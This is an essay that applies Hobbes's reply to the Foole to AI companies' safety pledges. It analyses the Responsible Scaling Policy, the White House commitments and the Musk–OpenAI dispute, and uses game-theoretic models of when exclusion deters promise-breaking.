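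Self-binding explains how it can be prudent to make a promise that one will later want to break. But it works only if something binds the promiser, and Hobbes thought words alone were too weak to do this. If Ben keeps his ladder and merely says he will come, he can still choose not to when the weekend arrives. Self-binding therefore fits Hobbes's case for a government that can enforce covenants better than it fits his claim that fear of losing confederates is enough.

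It also makes a pledge look rather odd if the company can revise it whenever it likes, because the company has kept the option that a binding promise would remove. A law that requires the company to follow its published policy comes closer to taking away Ben's ladder, although the company may still be free to rewrite the policy.

### The Foole who keeps quiet for years

Robson adds that before he starts, a secret Foole with a long life ahead of him should consider two drawbacks besides the risk of discovery.

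Robson treats guilt as one reason to keep covenants. He cites Chang and colleagues, who found that people often cooperate because they expect to feel guilty otherwise, even when selfishness would serve them better. He argues that the first few breaches will hurt most. Later ones may hurt less, but someone who no longer feels much guilt will break more covenants, which raises the risk of exposure.

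Each time the Foole deceives someone successfully, he also learns how easily others could be deceiving him. After enough successes, he can no longer trust his friends or business partners. This answers the detection problem, because he suffers whether or not anyone finds out.

Robson admits that people vary. Someone who already feels guilty about a lot may hardly notice one more broken promise, and an experienced cheat may get better at hiding what he does. Robson still argues that everyone should take the risk into account, because nobody can know in advance how he will react. But the risk should count for less if someone has already cheated several times without being troubled by it.

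Robson also considers a society where cheating is so common that the Foole might be wise to cheat first to protect himself. Robson suggests that if the Foole's neighbours are much like him, he can treat his own decision to keep a promise as evidence that they will keep theirs. This relies on a disputed view in decision theory, that people should choose the act that makes a good result most probable on the evidence, even if the act does nothing to cause it, just as Ben's keeping his word in secret does not make his neighbours more honest.

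These arguments go beyond what Hobbes wrote, though Robson takes encouragement from the introduction to *Leviathan*, which advises readers to learn about other people's passions by examining their own. These arguments would apply to a company only through the people in it, who can feel guilty about a broken pledge and wonder what other promises their colleagues would break.

### The Foole who declares his policy

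Hoekstra (1997), in *Hobbes and the Foole*, addresses the problem of secrecy by attributing a more modest aim to Hobbes. In Kiesselbach's summary, Hobbes wants to show only that it is irrational to declare openly that one intends to break covenants, or to break them so conspicuously and with such contempt for justice that the act amounts to a declaration.

Parts of the text support this reading. The Foole denies justice in his heart, "and sometimes also with his tongue", and the argument about confederates starts from a man who declares his policy. Peacock notes that Hobbes elsewhere allows people to declare things by their actions as well as their words. A man could therefore show everyone what he thinks of covenants without saying so.

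According to Peacock, Hoekstra thinks Hobbes had real people in mind, though it may seem unlikely that anyone would be foolish enough to announce such a policy. Some people in seventeenth-century England publicly claimed that subjects do not owe obedience to their sovereign in certain circumstances. On this reading, the Foole hopes to profit from the common mistake of accepting people who break covenants, and Hobbes warns him not to rely on it.

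Peter Hayes objected that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one", and Robson, who quotes him, agrees. If they are right, Hoekstra makes Hobbes's argument succeed by choosing an opponent who is easy to refute.

The opponent is easy to refute but may still be common. People openly say when they think it is acceptable to break their word, particularly if they expect their audience to accept their reasons. Hobbes's readers had just lived through a civil war in which they heard many such reasons.

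### What Hobbes cut from the Latin edition

The reply to the Foole is significantly shorter in the Latin *Leviathan*, which Hobbes published in 1668. He mainly removed the statement that a man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may reasonably do so.

Kiesselbach takes Hobbes's removal of these words as a sign that he was unhappy with his own argument. The words assume that everybody knows who broke the covenant, and critics have attacked the reply for that assumption. Kiesselbach says Hobbes revised the wording of almost no other chapter in the book's first two parts so carefully. Yet Hobbes never asked, in 1651 or 1668, what happens if the covenant-breaker is safe from discovery. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes removed the weak step because he could not repair it.

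He connects this to a change in Hobbes's view of contracts. In his earlier political works, Hobbes held that truly willing a contract makes it physically necessary that a person will keep it. The difficulty was then getting people to make contracts sincerely, and Hobbes did not need to give them reasons for keeping them. By the time of *Leviathan*, he had accepted that people can break contracts they sincerely made, so he had to explain why they should not, and he could appeal only to self-interest.

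Hoekstra noticed the same cut but explained it differently. He thinks Hobbes was slightly changing a claim that had always been modest, rather than hiding a failure.

The cut cannot settle the matter, because the text does not show why Hobbes made it. He removed words that strongly support Hoekstra's reading, which is awkward for Hoekstra, but Kiesselbach also has a difficulty, since the shorter passage leaves the Foole's question about secret breaches as open as before. The change is good evidence that Hobbes no longer wanted to say that every breach is a declaration, but weaker evidence that he thought his whole reply had failed.

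### The rational and the reasonable

*Reason and Justice* (2024) argues that commentators have reached contradictory interpretations because Hobbes's theory contains an unresolved tension between the rational and the reasonable, a distinction borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. Roughly, people are rational when they pursue their own ends effectively, and reasonable when they are willing to follow fair terms of cooperation as long as others do too.

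Some passages seem to support each side. Hobbes tells the Foole that breaking covenants is bad for the person who breaks them. Shortly afterwards, he says that an unjust man who happens to do something just is still unjust, because he acts for "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". He adds that "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found" makes an action truly just. Kiesselbach treats these remarks as slips that reveal Hobbes's lack of faith in his official argument. They could also show that he held both views and never decided between them.

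Several scholars have developed the second side. According to Worsnip, S. A. Lloyd thinks that for Hobbes a person acts against reason when he does what he would judge someone else unjustified in doing. On this reading, a developer that would condemn a rival for dropping a pledge would act against reason by dropping its own. Worsnip prefers a position in between. He thinks that people have only selfish reasons to make covenants, but that they are bound by the covenants they have made, even when keeping them is against their interests.

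Gauthier later moved in this direction too. In an essay in a 2022 collection, he argued that covenants create reasons that cannot be reduced to advantage, and that the Foole "has no conception of cooperation". Cohen, reviewing the collection in *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, doubts that this refutes the Foole. The Foole may be unable to see such reasons, as a colour-blind man cannot see red, in which case he has not made a mistake in his reasoning. Or there may be no such reasons, and Gauthier may be wrong to think he sees them.

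The Foole asked what he would gain by keeping his word, and anyone who gives this kind of answer is telling him that he should have asked a different question. The answer might persuade the rest of us, but Hobbes wanted an argument that would persuade the Foole.

### When a company revises a pledge in public

AI developers that have dropped or weakened safety pledges have mostly done so in public. The standard objection to Hobbes, that a promise-breaker may go undetected, therefore matters less here, because partners who stay with such a company could easily have noticed what it did.

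Hoekstra's reading matters more, because a company that revises a pledge usually explains why, and the explanation may amount to a declaration. Suppose one developer says its test for dangerous models measured the wrong thing and replaces it with a better one, while another says the test has become too expensive now that rivals are catching up. The second comes much closer to saying that it keeps its promises only while doing so benefits it. If it had said this from the start, for instance in a competitor clause, its partners would have had less reason to rely on the pledge and less reason to feel deceived.

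A company can revise its pledge openly and still hide the real reason. It may cite better science when it is worried about sales. Partners then have to judge its disposition from other evidence, such as whether its revisions always make its next model easier to release.

None of these scholars was writing about AI companies, so the predictions below extend their arguments to a new case. The predictions apply when partners see the revision as breaking a promise. Partners should react less strongly if the company has only used a right it clearly reserved.

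| Reading | Prediction for a company that openly revises a pledge and explains why |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case prudence (Hampton) | Each partner compares staying with leaving. The company loses those who expect to do better without it and keeps the rest. |
| Rules under risk of disaster (Kavka) | A prudent company will not revise the pledge if losing its partners' trust could ruin it, even if ruin is unlikely. It may do so if the worst result is a smaller profit. |
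| Constrained maximisation (Gauthier) | Partners treat the revision as evidence of the company's disposition. If they decide that it keeps promises only when they pay, they refuse deals that depend on trust. |
| Self-binding (Lovett) | Partners learn that the pledge did not bind the company. They ask for a contract, a law or some other real constraint before relying on it again. |
| The covert, long-term Foole (Robson) | The risk of exposure no longer matters, since the change is public. The remaining costs are guilt among the people responsible and a growing suspicion that others will drop their pledges too. |
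| The declared Foole (Hoekstra) | Partners exclude the company if its explanation amounts to saying that it keeps its word only when this pays. They have much less reason to do so if it is correcting a genuine mistake. |
| Hobbes's own dissatisfaction (Kiesselbach) | The threat of exclusion should be at its strongest, because everyone can identify the company. If partners knowingly stay, the reply has a problem besides secrecy. |
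| The rational against the reasonable (*Reason and Justice*) | Partners may disagree. Those who look only to their own benefit may stay, while those who care about fair terms may leave even at a cost to themselves. |

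## Whether a safety pledge is a covenant

Hobbes's reply to the Foole covers only covenants, so if a developer drops a pledge that never was one, its later success does not show that the reply is wrong. Hobbes's rules suggest five questions to ask about a pledge:

1. Did the company give up a right, or only say what it intended to do?
2. Who is the promisee, and did that person accept the promise?
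3. Has the promisee already done something in return?
4. Can the promisee release the company, or can the company release itself?
5. Does anyone have the power to make the company perform?

### Gifts, exchanges and prizes

Hobbes thinks people take on obligations by giving up rights. A man can renounce a right without caring who benefits, or transfer it to someone he wants to benefit. Either way he has to give a clear sign that he has done so, and words about the future are often too weak. If Ben tells Anna "I will give you my ladder tomorrow", he has not given it to her yet, and on Hobbes's view he owes her nothing. If he says "I give you my ladder, and you can collect it tomorrow", he has already transferred the right to her.

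Words about the future create an obligation when they are part of an exchange. Anna mended Ben's roof because he said he would mend hers. She would not have gone first if she had taken his words as a mere forecast, and Ben was happy for her to take them as a promise. Hobbes similarly says that a man who offers a prize for winning a race owes it to the winner, even though the prize is a gift and the offer is about the future. His reason is that the man should not have let people run if he did not mean the offer.

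Most safety pledges say what a company "will" do, and nobody pays the company to make them, so they look like promises of a gift, as Ben's first remark about the ladder did. A company may hope a pledge will improve its reputation, but Hobbes lists the hope of a reputation for charity among the reasons people make gifts. But his example of the race is a good argument for the other side. Hobbes thinks someone who offers a prize to the winner is bound by the offer because he let the runners race for it. Similarly, if a developer publishes a pause commitment and an engineer turns down a better-paid job elsewhere because of it, the developer has let her act on its promise.

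Hobbes also says there is no covenant unless both sides accept it, so people cannot covenant with animals, or with God except through someone who speaks for him. A pledge to humanity has the same problem, since nobody has the authority to accept it on everyone's behalf. A government can at least accept a promise for its own citizens.

### The master, the servant and the stranger

The person harmed by a broken promise may not be the person to whom it was made. In Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a modernised text of chapter 15, Hobbes imagines a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and a servant who does not hand it over. The servant had promised the stranger nothing, but he had covenanted to obey his master. Hobbes uses "injury" to mean the breach of a covenant with someone, so he says that the injury is to the master, although the damage falls on the stranger.

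Suppose a developer promises a government that it will test its models for help with biological weapons. It skips the tests, and a criminal uses a model to carry out an attack. Like the stranger, the victims suffer the harm, but only the government can complain that the developer broke its word. The government could also have released the developer from its promise beforehand without asking the victims.

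Hobbes says private people may forgive one another's debts but not robberies, because a robbery also wrongs the commonwealth. So if a law requires safety tests, no customer or business partner can excuse the developer from them.

Investors and customers could hurt a developer most by refusing to deal with it, but they are usually neither the promisee nor the most likely victims, and many of them would gain from an earlier release. A man who betrays one member of Hobbes's confederation shows the others that he may betray them too. A firm that buys an AI model to write software is less exposed, because the code is no worse if the developer skipped a test for biological weapons. The firm has a commercial reason to leave only if it thinks the developer will also break its promises to customers.

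### A framework that the company can rewrite

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced a version with firmer unilateral commitments, a "living document", and the policy sets out how it can be changed. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what has changed.

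For Hobbes, a promisee who releases the promiser hands back the right he received. If the promiser can take that right back whenever he likes, it is hard to see how he ever gave it away. Hobbes makes this point about sovereigns in chapter 26, arguing that someone bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself.

The policy still commits Anthropic to something. Suppose Ben tells Anna that he will come on Saturday unless he puts a note through her door first. She has no firm claim to his labour, but she can complain if he stays at home without leaving a note. In the same way, Anthropic would break its word if it ignored the version in force without publishing a new one. Notice is more useful the earlier it comes, but Anthropic allows itself to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

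The policy also mixes promises with things that Anthropic expressly declines to promise:

- It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and says it will grade its own progress towards them. These are statements of intention.
- It recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. This is a real promise with a condition, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition holds.
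- It promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. This comes closest to a covenant. The employees are identifiable, they can accept by taking the job, and they work in return.

California's law adds a power to compel, though only to follow whatever version the company has published.

### What the White House gave in return

The White House commitments of 2023 have a more obvious promisee, because the companies made their promises to the United States government, which welcomed them. What the government did in exchange is less clear.

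One answer is that the government held back when it could have pressed for binding rules in July 2023, and the companies gained from that restraint. If the restraint was the government's side of a bargain, the government performed first and the companies are in Ben's position. This could be true even without a written promise from the government, because Hobbes accepts that people can show their will by not acting.

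But the government's restraint counts as performance only if it was part of the deal. If Anna happens not to sue Ben, she has not thereby performed her side of a bargain with him. The document contains no promise by the government not to regulate. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations replaced them, which suggests that both sides expected the government to keep its right to make rules. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. To treat the restraint as first performance, one would need evidence that officials had a rule ready and put it aside because of the pledges.

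Without that evidence, the commitments look more like a gift made in the hope of goodwill, or like promises for the future with no security on either side. Even if they were a covenant, Hobbes's rules would allow the government to release the companies from it. A new administration could do so even though the danger to the public was the same as before.

### Musk's donations and OpenAI's founding purpose

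The dispute over OpenAI's structure is closer to the two roofs, because one party had already paid. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a court filing, stated that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI changed "open source technology" to "distribute it". Even the original wording was loose, since a company can seek to do something and fail, or decide that it is not applicable.

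Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, donated about $38 million. According to the judge's account of the evidence in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the founders began to discuss a for-profit structure in 2017. Musk wrote that September that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances, but he wrote in his private notes that November that "it was a lie" if three months later they were "doing b-corp", a type of for-profit company.

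Musk left the board in February 2018 and paid nearly $10 million more towards OpenAI's rent over the next three years. OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there.

On Musk's account, this is almost exactly Hobbes's example, with Musk as the master who handed over money, OpenAI as the servant, and the public as the stranger who was supposed to benefit. The remedy he sought also fits the example. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

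OpenAI says Musk made a gift. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came without conditions. OpenAI had argued earlier that general-purpose donations do not create a charitable trust, an arrangement in which the recipient must use property for a stated charitable purpose. Hobbes's fourth law of nature still requires someone who receives a gift to try to give the donor no reasonable cause to regret it. Hobbes calls a breach of this law ingratitude, which he distinguishes from injustice.

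The court never settled which account was right. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given so much without a written contract, his lawyer answered that the relationship was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). She dismissed his express contract claim and he later dropped his implied contract claim, which left the question of whether his donations had created a trust. Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to block OpenAI's conversion if they had, but in March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she ruled that a donor could sue to enforce such a trust and that the evidence left a genuine dispute about whether the terms of Musk's donations required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and be open source.

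Even if Musk had attached conditions, he might have released OpenAI from them later. Altman sent him a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Hobbes counts silence as a possible sign of a person's will, and says that nobody is injured by what he has agreed to. But silence is hard to read as consent to something a person has not heard about, and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how much OpenAI was moving out of the nonprofit.

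On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal. A time limit determines whether a court will still enforce a claim, but for Hobbes only performance or forgiveness ends the obligation itself. OpenAI's win therefore does not make it an example of either a proven promise-breaker who escaped punishment or a company that kept its word.

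In March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about Altman's commercial plans and wondered in writing whether OpenAI's big donors knew of them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion the next year and had OpenAI state in the contract that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. Companies often ask for such assurances, so this one does not prove that Microsoft had doubts. The assurance would still matter under Hobbes's rule that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, since OpenAI could not give Microsoft any right it had already given to Musk.

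### Why exclusion might not depend on a covenant

If a pledge was only a gift or a statement of intention, a company that drops it has done nothing unjust in Hobbes's sense, so the Foole's question does not arise. Such cases therefore don't count against Hobbes's reply, but this also means the reply has little bearing on most of what AI developers have promised.

The obvious answer is that partners care about how someone will behave, whatever the legal form of his promise. Suppose Ben tells five neighbours that he will probably help with their roofs, and then never turns up. He has broken no covenant, but none of them will want to work on his roof first. Hobbes's account of gratitude supports this. He says that if people see that their gifts will come to nothing, they will not begin to trust or help each other, and will remain in a state of war. That outcome is much the same as exclusion,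 and it does not require a covenant.

This seems right, but the form of the promise still affects how much a partner can learn. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is reliable. She believes a reliable company would break a firm promise in 5 per cent of cases and an unreliable one in 50 per cent. If the company breaks such a promise, the chance that it is reliable falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent. Now suppose the pledge has a clause allowing the company to revise it, and she believes a reliable company would use the clause in 40 per cent of cases and an unreliable one in 60 per cent. If the company uses the clause, the chance falls only to 40 per cent.

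A developer that expects to change its mind can therefore protect its reputation by promising less, though people will then rely less on the pledge.

### Partners who have broken their word to others

Ben cannot excuse himself with Anna's record with other people, because he could have considered it before he agreed. Hobbes aims this rule at people who accept that they should keep their covenants but make exceptions for heretics and for "such as use not to perform their covenant to others", meaning habitual covenant-breakers.

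A developer therefore cannot drop a promise to its staff or to a government because a rival has a bad record, since the promise was not made to the rival. If the developer wants to be free to respond to rivals, it has to include a competitor clause from the start. The case is slightly different if the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were making promises to one another. A company that signed knowing that another signatory had a history of broken pledges could not later use that history as an excuse. But a new breach might excuse it if neither side had performed yet and nobody could compel them to.

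The rule also protects the promise-breaker. An investor who has agreed to pay in instalments still owes the next one after learning that the company broke its word to someone else, and a supplier with a five-year contract still has to deliver. This is hard to reconcile with the reply to the Foole, in which Hobbes expects confederates to throw out a man who breaks his covenant. Hobbes could answer that such a man has broken his word to the group itself, which gives its members a new reason to fear him.

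Everyone else must wait until the next agreement to exclude a developer, when they can refuse to renew a contract or ask for more security before signing another. A developer with long contracts for its funding and computing power may have little to fear from them for several years.

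## Formal models of when exclusion deters

A loss several years away counts for less than an equal gain today, so a company with long contracts may find breaking a promise worthwhile even if its partners eventually leave. Whether exclusion deters the company depends on how much it gains from breaking the promise, how many partners leave, how likely they are to find out, and how much it cares about later years. Game theorists have built models that combine these quantities.

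### The Covenant Game

Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, imagines a community whose members meet in pairs, round after round, often with a different partner each time. At each meeting, a player can perform (make a covenant and keep it), double-cross (make one and break it) or boycott (refuse to make one). In this table of payoffs, the row player's result comes first:

| | Partner performs | Partner double-crosses | Partner boycotts |
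|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1 + *g* | 0, 0 |
| Double-cross | 1 + *g*, −*l* | −*c*, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| Boycott | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here *g* is the extra gain from double-crossing a partner who performs, *l* is the victim's loss, and *c* is the smaller loss each suffers if both double-cross. A player who boycotts works alone and gets 0. If two players meet only once and *c* is above zero, the only stable outcome is that both boycott, because neither can expect the other to perform and boycotting is better than a mutual double-cross.

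The option to boycott makes the Covenant Game closer to Hobbes than the prisoner's dilemma is. In a prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a cheat only by cheating him back, so an onlooker may not be able to tell a punishment from an offence. In the Covenant Game, players punish by refusing to deal, so a double-cross is always an offence. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, reports a similar result for games in which players see only a record of each other's past actions. Cooperation is more robust when players can punish by leaving, because nobody is tempted to leave a partner she expects to cooperate.

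Vanderschraaf then lets the game go on indefinitely and has everyone follow what he calls the Humean strategy, after the philosopher David Hume, who warned that a promise-breaker will never be trusted again. Players perform with the innocent and boycott the guilty. Let *p* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a benefit one round from now is worth today. Let *x* be the chance that a player has a partner in any given round, and *q* the chance that the whole community learns of a breach. The strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it while the others follow it, if

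*p* ≥ (1 + *g* − *x*) / (1 + *g* − *x* + *qx*)

The condition comes from comparing the benefits of keeping faith with those of double-crossing. A player who keeps faith expects *x* in this round and every later one. A player who double-crosses gets 1 + *g* now. With probability *q* he is found out and gets nothing in every later round; otherwise he carries on as before. A benefit of 1 in every future round is worth *p*/(1 − *p*) today, so his expected future loss from double-crossing is *qx* · *p*/(1 − *p*). He should keep faith if this loss is at least his immediate gain, 1 + *g* − *x*, which rearranges into the condition above.

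Suppose that double-crossing doubles a player's payoff for the round (*g* = 1) and that he always has a partner (*x* = 1). If everyone is sure to find out, he should keep his word as long as the discount factor *p* is at least 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.67 if the chance of discovery is one half, and to 0.91 if it is one in ten. If there is no chance of discovery, no discount factor is high enough.

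The condition is stricter than necessary when *x* is below 1, because it treats the gain from cheating as certain but having a partner this round as only a chance. Once Ben knows that Anna has worked on his roof, he should keep his promise if *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *qx*). With *g* = 1, *q* = 1 and a partner every other round, this lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.67.

In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf interprets the discount factor as how likely a player thinks it is that there will be another round. A company that may run out of money next year therefore has a low discount factor, even if its managers are patient.

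These results show that it *can* be rational to keep covenants, but Hobbes claims that it must be. The same game has other equilibria, including one in which everyone always boycotts. Vanderschraaf adds that if people perform with everyone regardless of the past, the Foole does best by cheating them every time. Until someone breaks a covenant, a community that would punish every breach behaves the same way as one that would punish none. The first developer to drop a pledge therefore could not have predicted its partners' reaction from how they had treated companies that kept theirs.

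### What a breach reveals

In the Covenant Game, even players who lost nothing from a breach boycott the breaker, because that is the rule everyone follows. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson 2013) contrasts this with a second approach, in which past behaviour is evidence of what kind of player someone is.

In one example, a firm can make a high or a low effort, and each of a series of customers chooses a customised or a standard product. Low effort is always more profitable for the firm in the short run. The customised product gives a customer a payoff of 3 if the firm makes a high effort and 0 if it makes a low one. The standard product gives her 2 if effort is high and 1 if it is low. She should therefore order the customised product if she thinks a high effort is at least 50 per cent likely.

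Now suppose customers think there is a small chance that this firm always makes a high effort, whatever the cost. Each time it surprises them with good work, they think this is more likely, and eventually they order the customised product. A patient firm can therefore profit by imitating one that never cuts corners. If customers can see its effort, a single lapse proves that it is not that kind of firm.

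This gives some support to Hobbes's claim, which he later cut, that a man who breaks his covenant declares what he thinks of covenants. But the lapse proves only that the firm does not always keep its promises. Customers who never believed it always did will learn little and may have no reason to leave.

### When only some partners leave

Vanderschraaf's players all shun a known breaker. Investors, customers and suppliers may not act together like this, so it is useful to extend his calculation, though the extension is not his. Suppose the breaker has a partner every round (*x* = 1). After a single breach becomes known, a share *e* of his partners leaves for good. He keeps his word from then on, and the rest deal with him as before. He gains *g* once and loses an expected *qe* in every later round, so keeping faith pays when

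*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *qe*)

With *g* = 1 and certain discovery, the results are:

| Share of partners who leave | Discount factor needed for keeping faith to pay | Future loss from a breach if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 5% | about 0.95 | 0.45 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, someone who gains 1 by breaking a promise breaks even if one partner in nine leaves. Hobbes therefore doesn't need everyone to shun the breaker, at least when the gain is this modest. If only one in twenty leaves, the breaker loses 0.45, so the breach benefits him.

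The share should measure what partners contribute rather than how many they are. A developer might hardly notice losing thousands of small customers, but be unable to train its next model after losing one supplier of computing power.

How long partners stay away also matters. If every partner leaves but returns after one round, the breaker loses only 0.9 and still comes out ahead. If they stay away for two rounds, he loses 1.71 and would have done better to keep his word.

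The calculation assumes that the breaker will not cheat his remaining partners too. If no more than half his partners had left, and the rest would stay whatever he did, he could cheat at every opportunity and do better than an honest player at any discount factor. Clara was therefore sensible to make Ben mend her roof first.

### Breaking a promise to win a decisive prize

A kingdom was Hobbes's hardest case because a successful rebel gains more than one round's profit. To include something similar here, suppose that a breach raises the chance of winning a prize of extra value *V* by an amount *π*. Breach then pays when

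*g* + *πV* > *qe* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

At a discount factor of 0.9, with certain discovery and full exclusion, the right side is 9. If *g* is 1, a breach benefits the developer only if *πV* is more than 8. If the breach adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, the prize has to be worth more than 80 rounds of honest cooperation. If it adds one percentage point, the prize has to be worth more than 800 rounds. If only a quarter of partners leave, these thresholds fall to 12.5 and 125 rounds.

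*π* is only the amount that a breach adds to a developer's chance of winning, so it is easy to overestimate by using the whole chance. If a developer has a 30 per cent chance when it keeps its pledge and a 32 per cent chance when it breaks it, *π* is two percentage points, and the prize has to be worth more than 400 rounds for the breach to be worthwhile.

Winning might also leave the developer with no need for partners, in which case exclusion would hurt it only if it lost. In the same example, it would then have a 68 per cent chance of losing 9, and a prize worth more than 256 rounds would be enough.

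Hobbes's best reply is that a developer needs its partners to win. If investors and chip suppliers leave halfway through the race, the breach may *reduce* the developer's chance of winning. *π* is then negative, and a bigger prize makes the breach a worse choice. This reply is strong against a developer that still has to raise money and rent computing power, but weaker against one that already has what it needs for the decisive model.

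Breaking a safety pledge may also raise the risk of a disaster that ruins the developer. If ruin means the same loss of 9, one extra percentage point of risk adds only 0.09 to the developer's expected loss, however many other people would be harmed. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore find a breach worthwhile even when it is very bad for everyone else.

It is much harder to say whether developers expect such a prize. The promise to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This suggests that being ahead matters a good deal to the company's willingness to delay. But the policy also allows for a company losing its lead, whereas rivals could not catch up with a company that won the formula's prize. Wanting another year of strong sales is an ordinary commercial motive, and belongs in *g*. An internal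 forecast or investor pitch that described the winner's position as permanent would be better evidence that a developer believes in a decisive prize.

A developer that held this belief would also be approaching a last round, and a last round can undermine cooperation. Vanderschraaf describes an argument by Gregory Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will live to make more than a million covenants. Nobody has a reason to perform in the final one, since no later covenants depend on it. Nobody then has a reason to perform in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier covenant, back to the first.

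The argument holds only if everyone knows that everyone is rational and that there is a limit, and knows that the others know this too. Real partners are seldom this sure of one another. Still, an investor who thinks a developer will soon stop needing her has reason to ask for security now.

### Gossip and Fooles who lie

Vanderschraaf's condition relies on something like a public announcement, which tells everyone at once who is guilty. To see whether gossip could replace it, he used a computer model that Gaylord and D'Andria published in 1998. The players fill 70 per cent of the cells in a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join. In each round, a player turns in a random direction and moves into the next cell if it is empty. If someone is there and facing him, they play the Covenant Game, with *g* = 1, *c* = 1 and *l* = 2.

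Half the players are Humeans, who keep blacklists of double-crossers and exchange them with their partners. The other half are Fooles. In the original version, the Fooles are naive. They double-cross everyone except those who have double-crossed them before, and they never lie about who is guilty. Over 500 rounds, their bad reputation spreads quickly. The Humeans' average total rises steadily, while the Fooles' gradually falls.

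Vanderschraaf then made the Fooles slightly cleverer. They double-crossed only a third of the time, at random, and added their victims' names to the blacklists they passed on. Humeans who believed these lists refused to deal with the victims, and so never heard the victims' warnings. The Fooles were ahead of the Humeans throughout the 500 rounds.

He also ran the model for 1,000 rounds with different mixtures of players:

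| Fooles in the population | How often they double-cross | Do they lie? | Who does better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | always | no | Fooles |
| 50% | one third of the time | yes | Fooles |
| 50% | three quarters of the time | yes | Fooles at first, but they lose their lead by round 600 |
| 25% | one third of the time | yes | Fooles at first, then Humeans |
| 75% | one third of the time | yes | Fooles, while the Humeans' average keeps falling below zero |
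| 90% | three quarters of the time | yes | Fooles, by a growing margin |

Hobbes's reply holds up best when most people are honest and the Fooles are greedy. Even Fooles who tell the truth do better than Humeans when 95 per cent of the population is like them, because almost everyone the few Humeans meet is a new cheat.

The players in these runs never change strategy, and Humeans believe every blacklist they receive, even though a long blacklist might be a reason to doubt the partner who shared it. The runs are therefore good evidence that gossip *can* fail, but they don't show how often it would fail among people who check what they hear.

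Partners can learn what a developer promised from its published pledges, but they may need gossip to learn whether it ran a test properly or ignored a warning. A developer under suspicion can respond by accusing its critics.

### Punishing those who deal with a breaker

A boycott hurts the people who take part in it. If Clara refuses to deal with Ben, she loses the only neighbour who can do lead flashing. The whole street benefits when cheats are discouraged, so she would rather leave the boycotting to others.

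Vanderschraaf's Humean strategy deals with this by treating an innocent player as guilty if she makes a covenant with a guilty one, whether or not she keeps it. If Clara helped Ben, she would then lose the help of everyone else on the street. Under the same rule, a cloud provider that kept renting computers to an AI company known to have broken its safety promises would lose its own customers.

The rule makes exclusion a stronger deterrent, but it makes no allowance for mistakes. Vanderschraaf notes that if players have any chance of making a mistake in each round, everyone will eventually boycott everyone else. With a 1 per cent chance per round, about half the players would be guilty after 69 rounds. False reports of guilt can have the same effect.

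Excluding developers who break promises deters little when nearly all of them have done so. If every leading developer has broken some pledge, a bank that insists on a clean record cannot buy any leading model, so it has to give up the technology or relax its standard. If it relaxes its standard, one more breach does little to set a developer apart from its rivals. A company can therefore expect more lenient treatment for a breach that comes after everyone else's than for one that comes first.

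Even well-informed partners may prefer to put up with some cheating. Vanderschraaf proves that the game has equilibria in which some players occasionally double-cross others, who tolerate it because starting a cycle of boycotts would leave them worse off. In the simulations, a player loses 2 when her partner double-crosses her and gains 1 when he keeps their agreement. If her only alternative is to work alone, she is better off dealing with him as long as he cheats her less than a third of the time.

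A pattern of such cases would refute Hobbes's reply, since the breaker can predict that a well-informed partner will stay.

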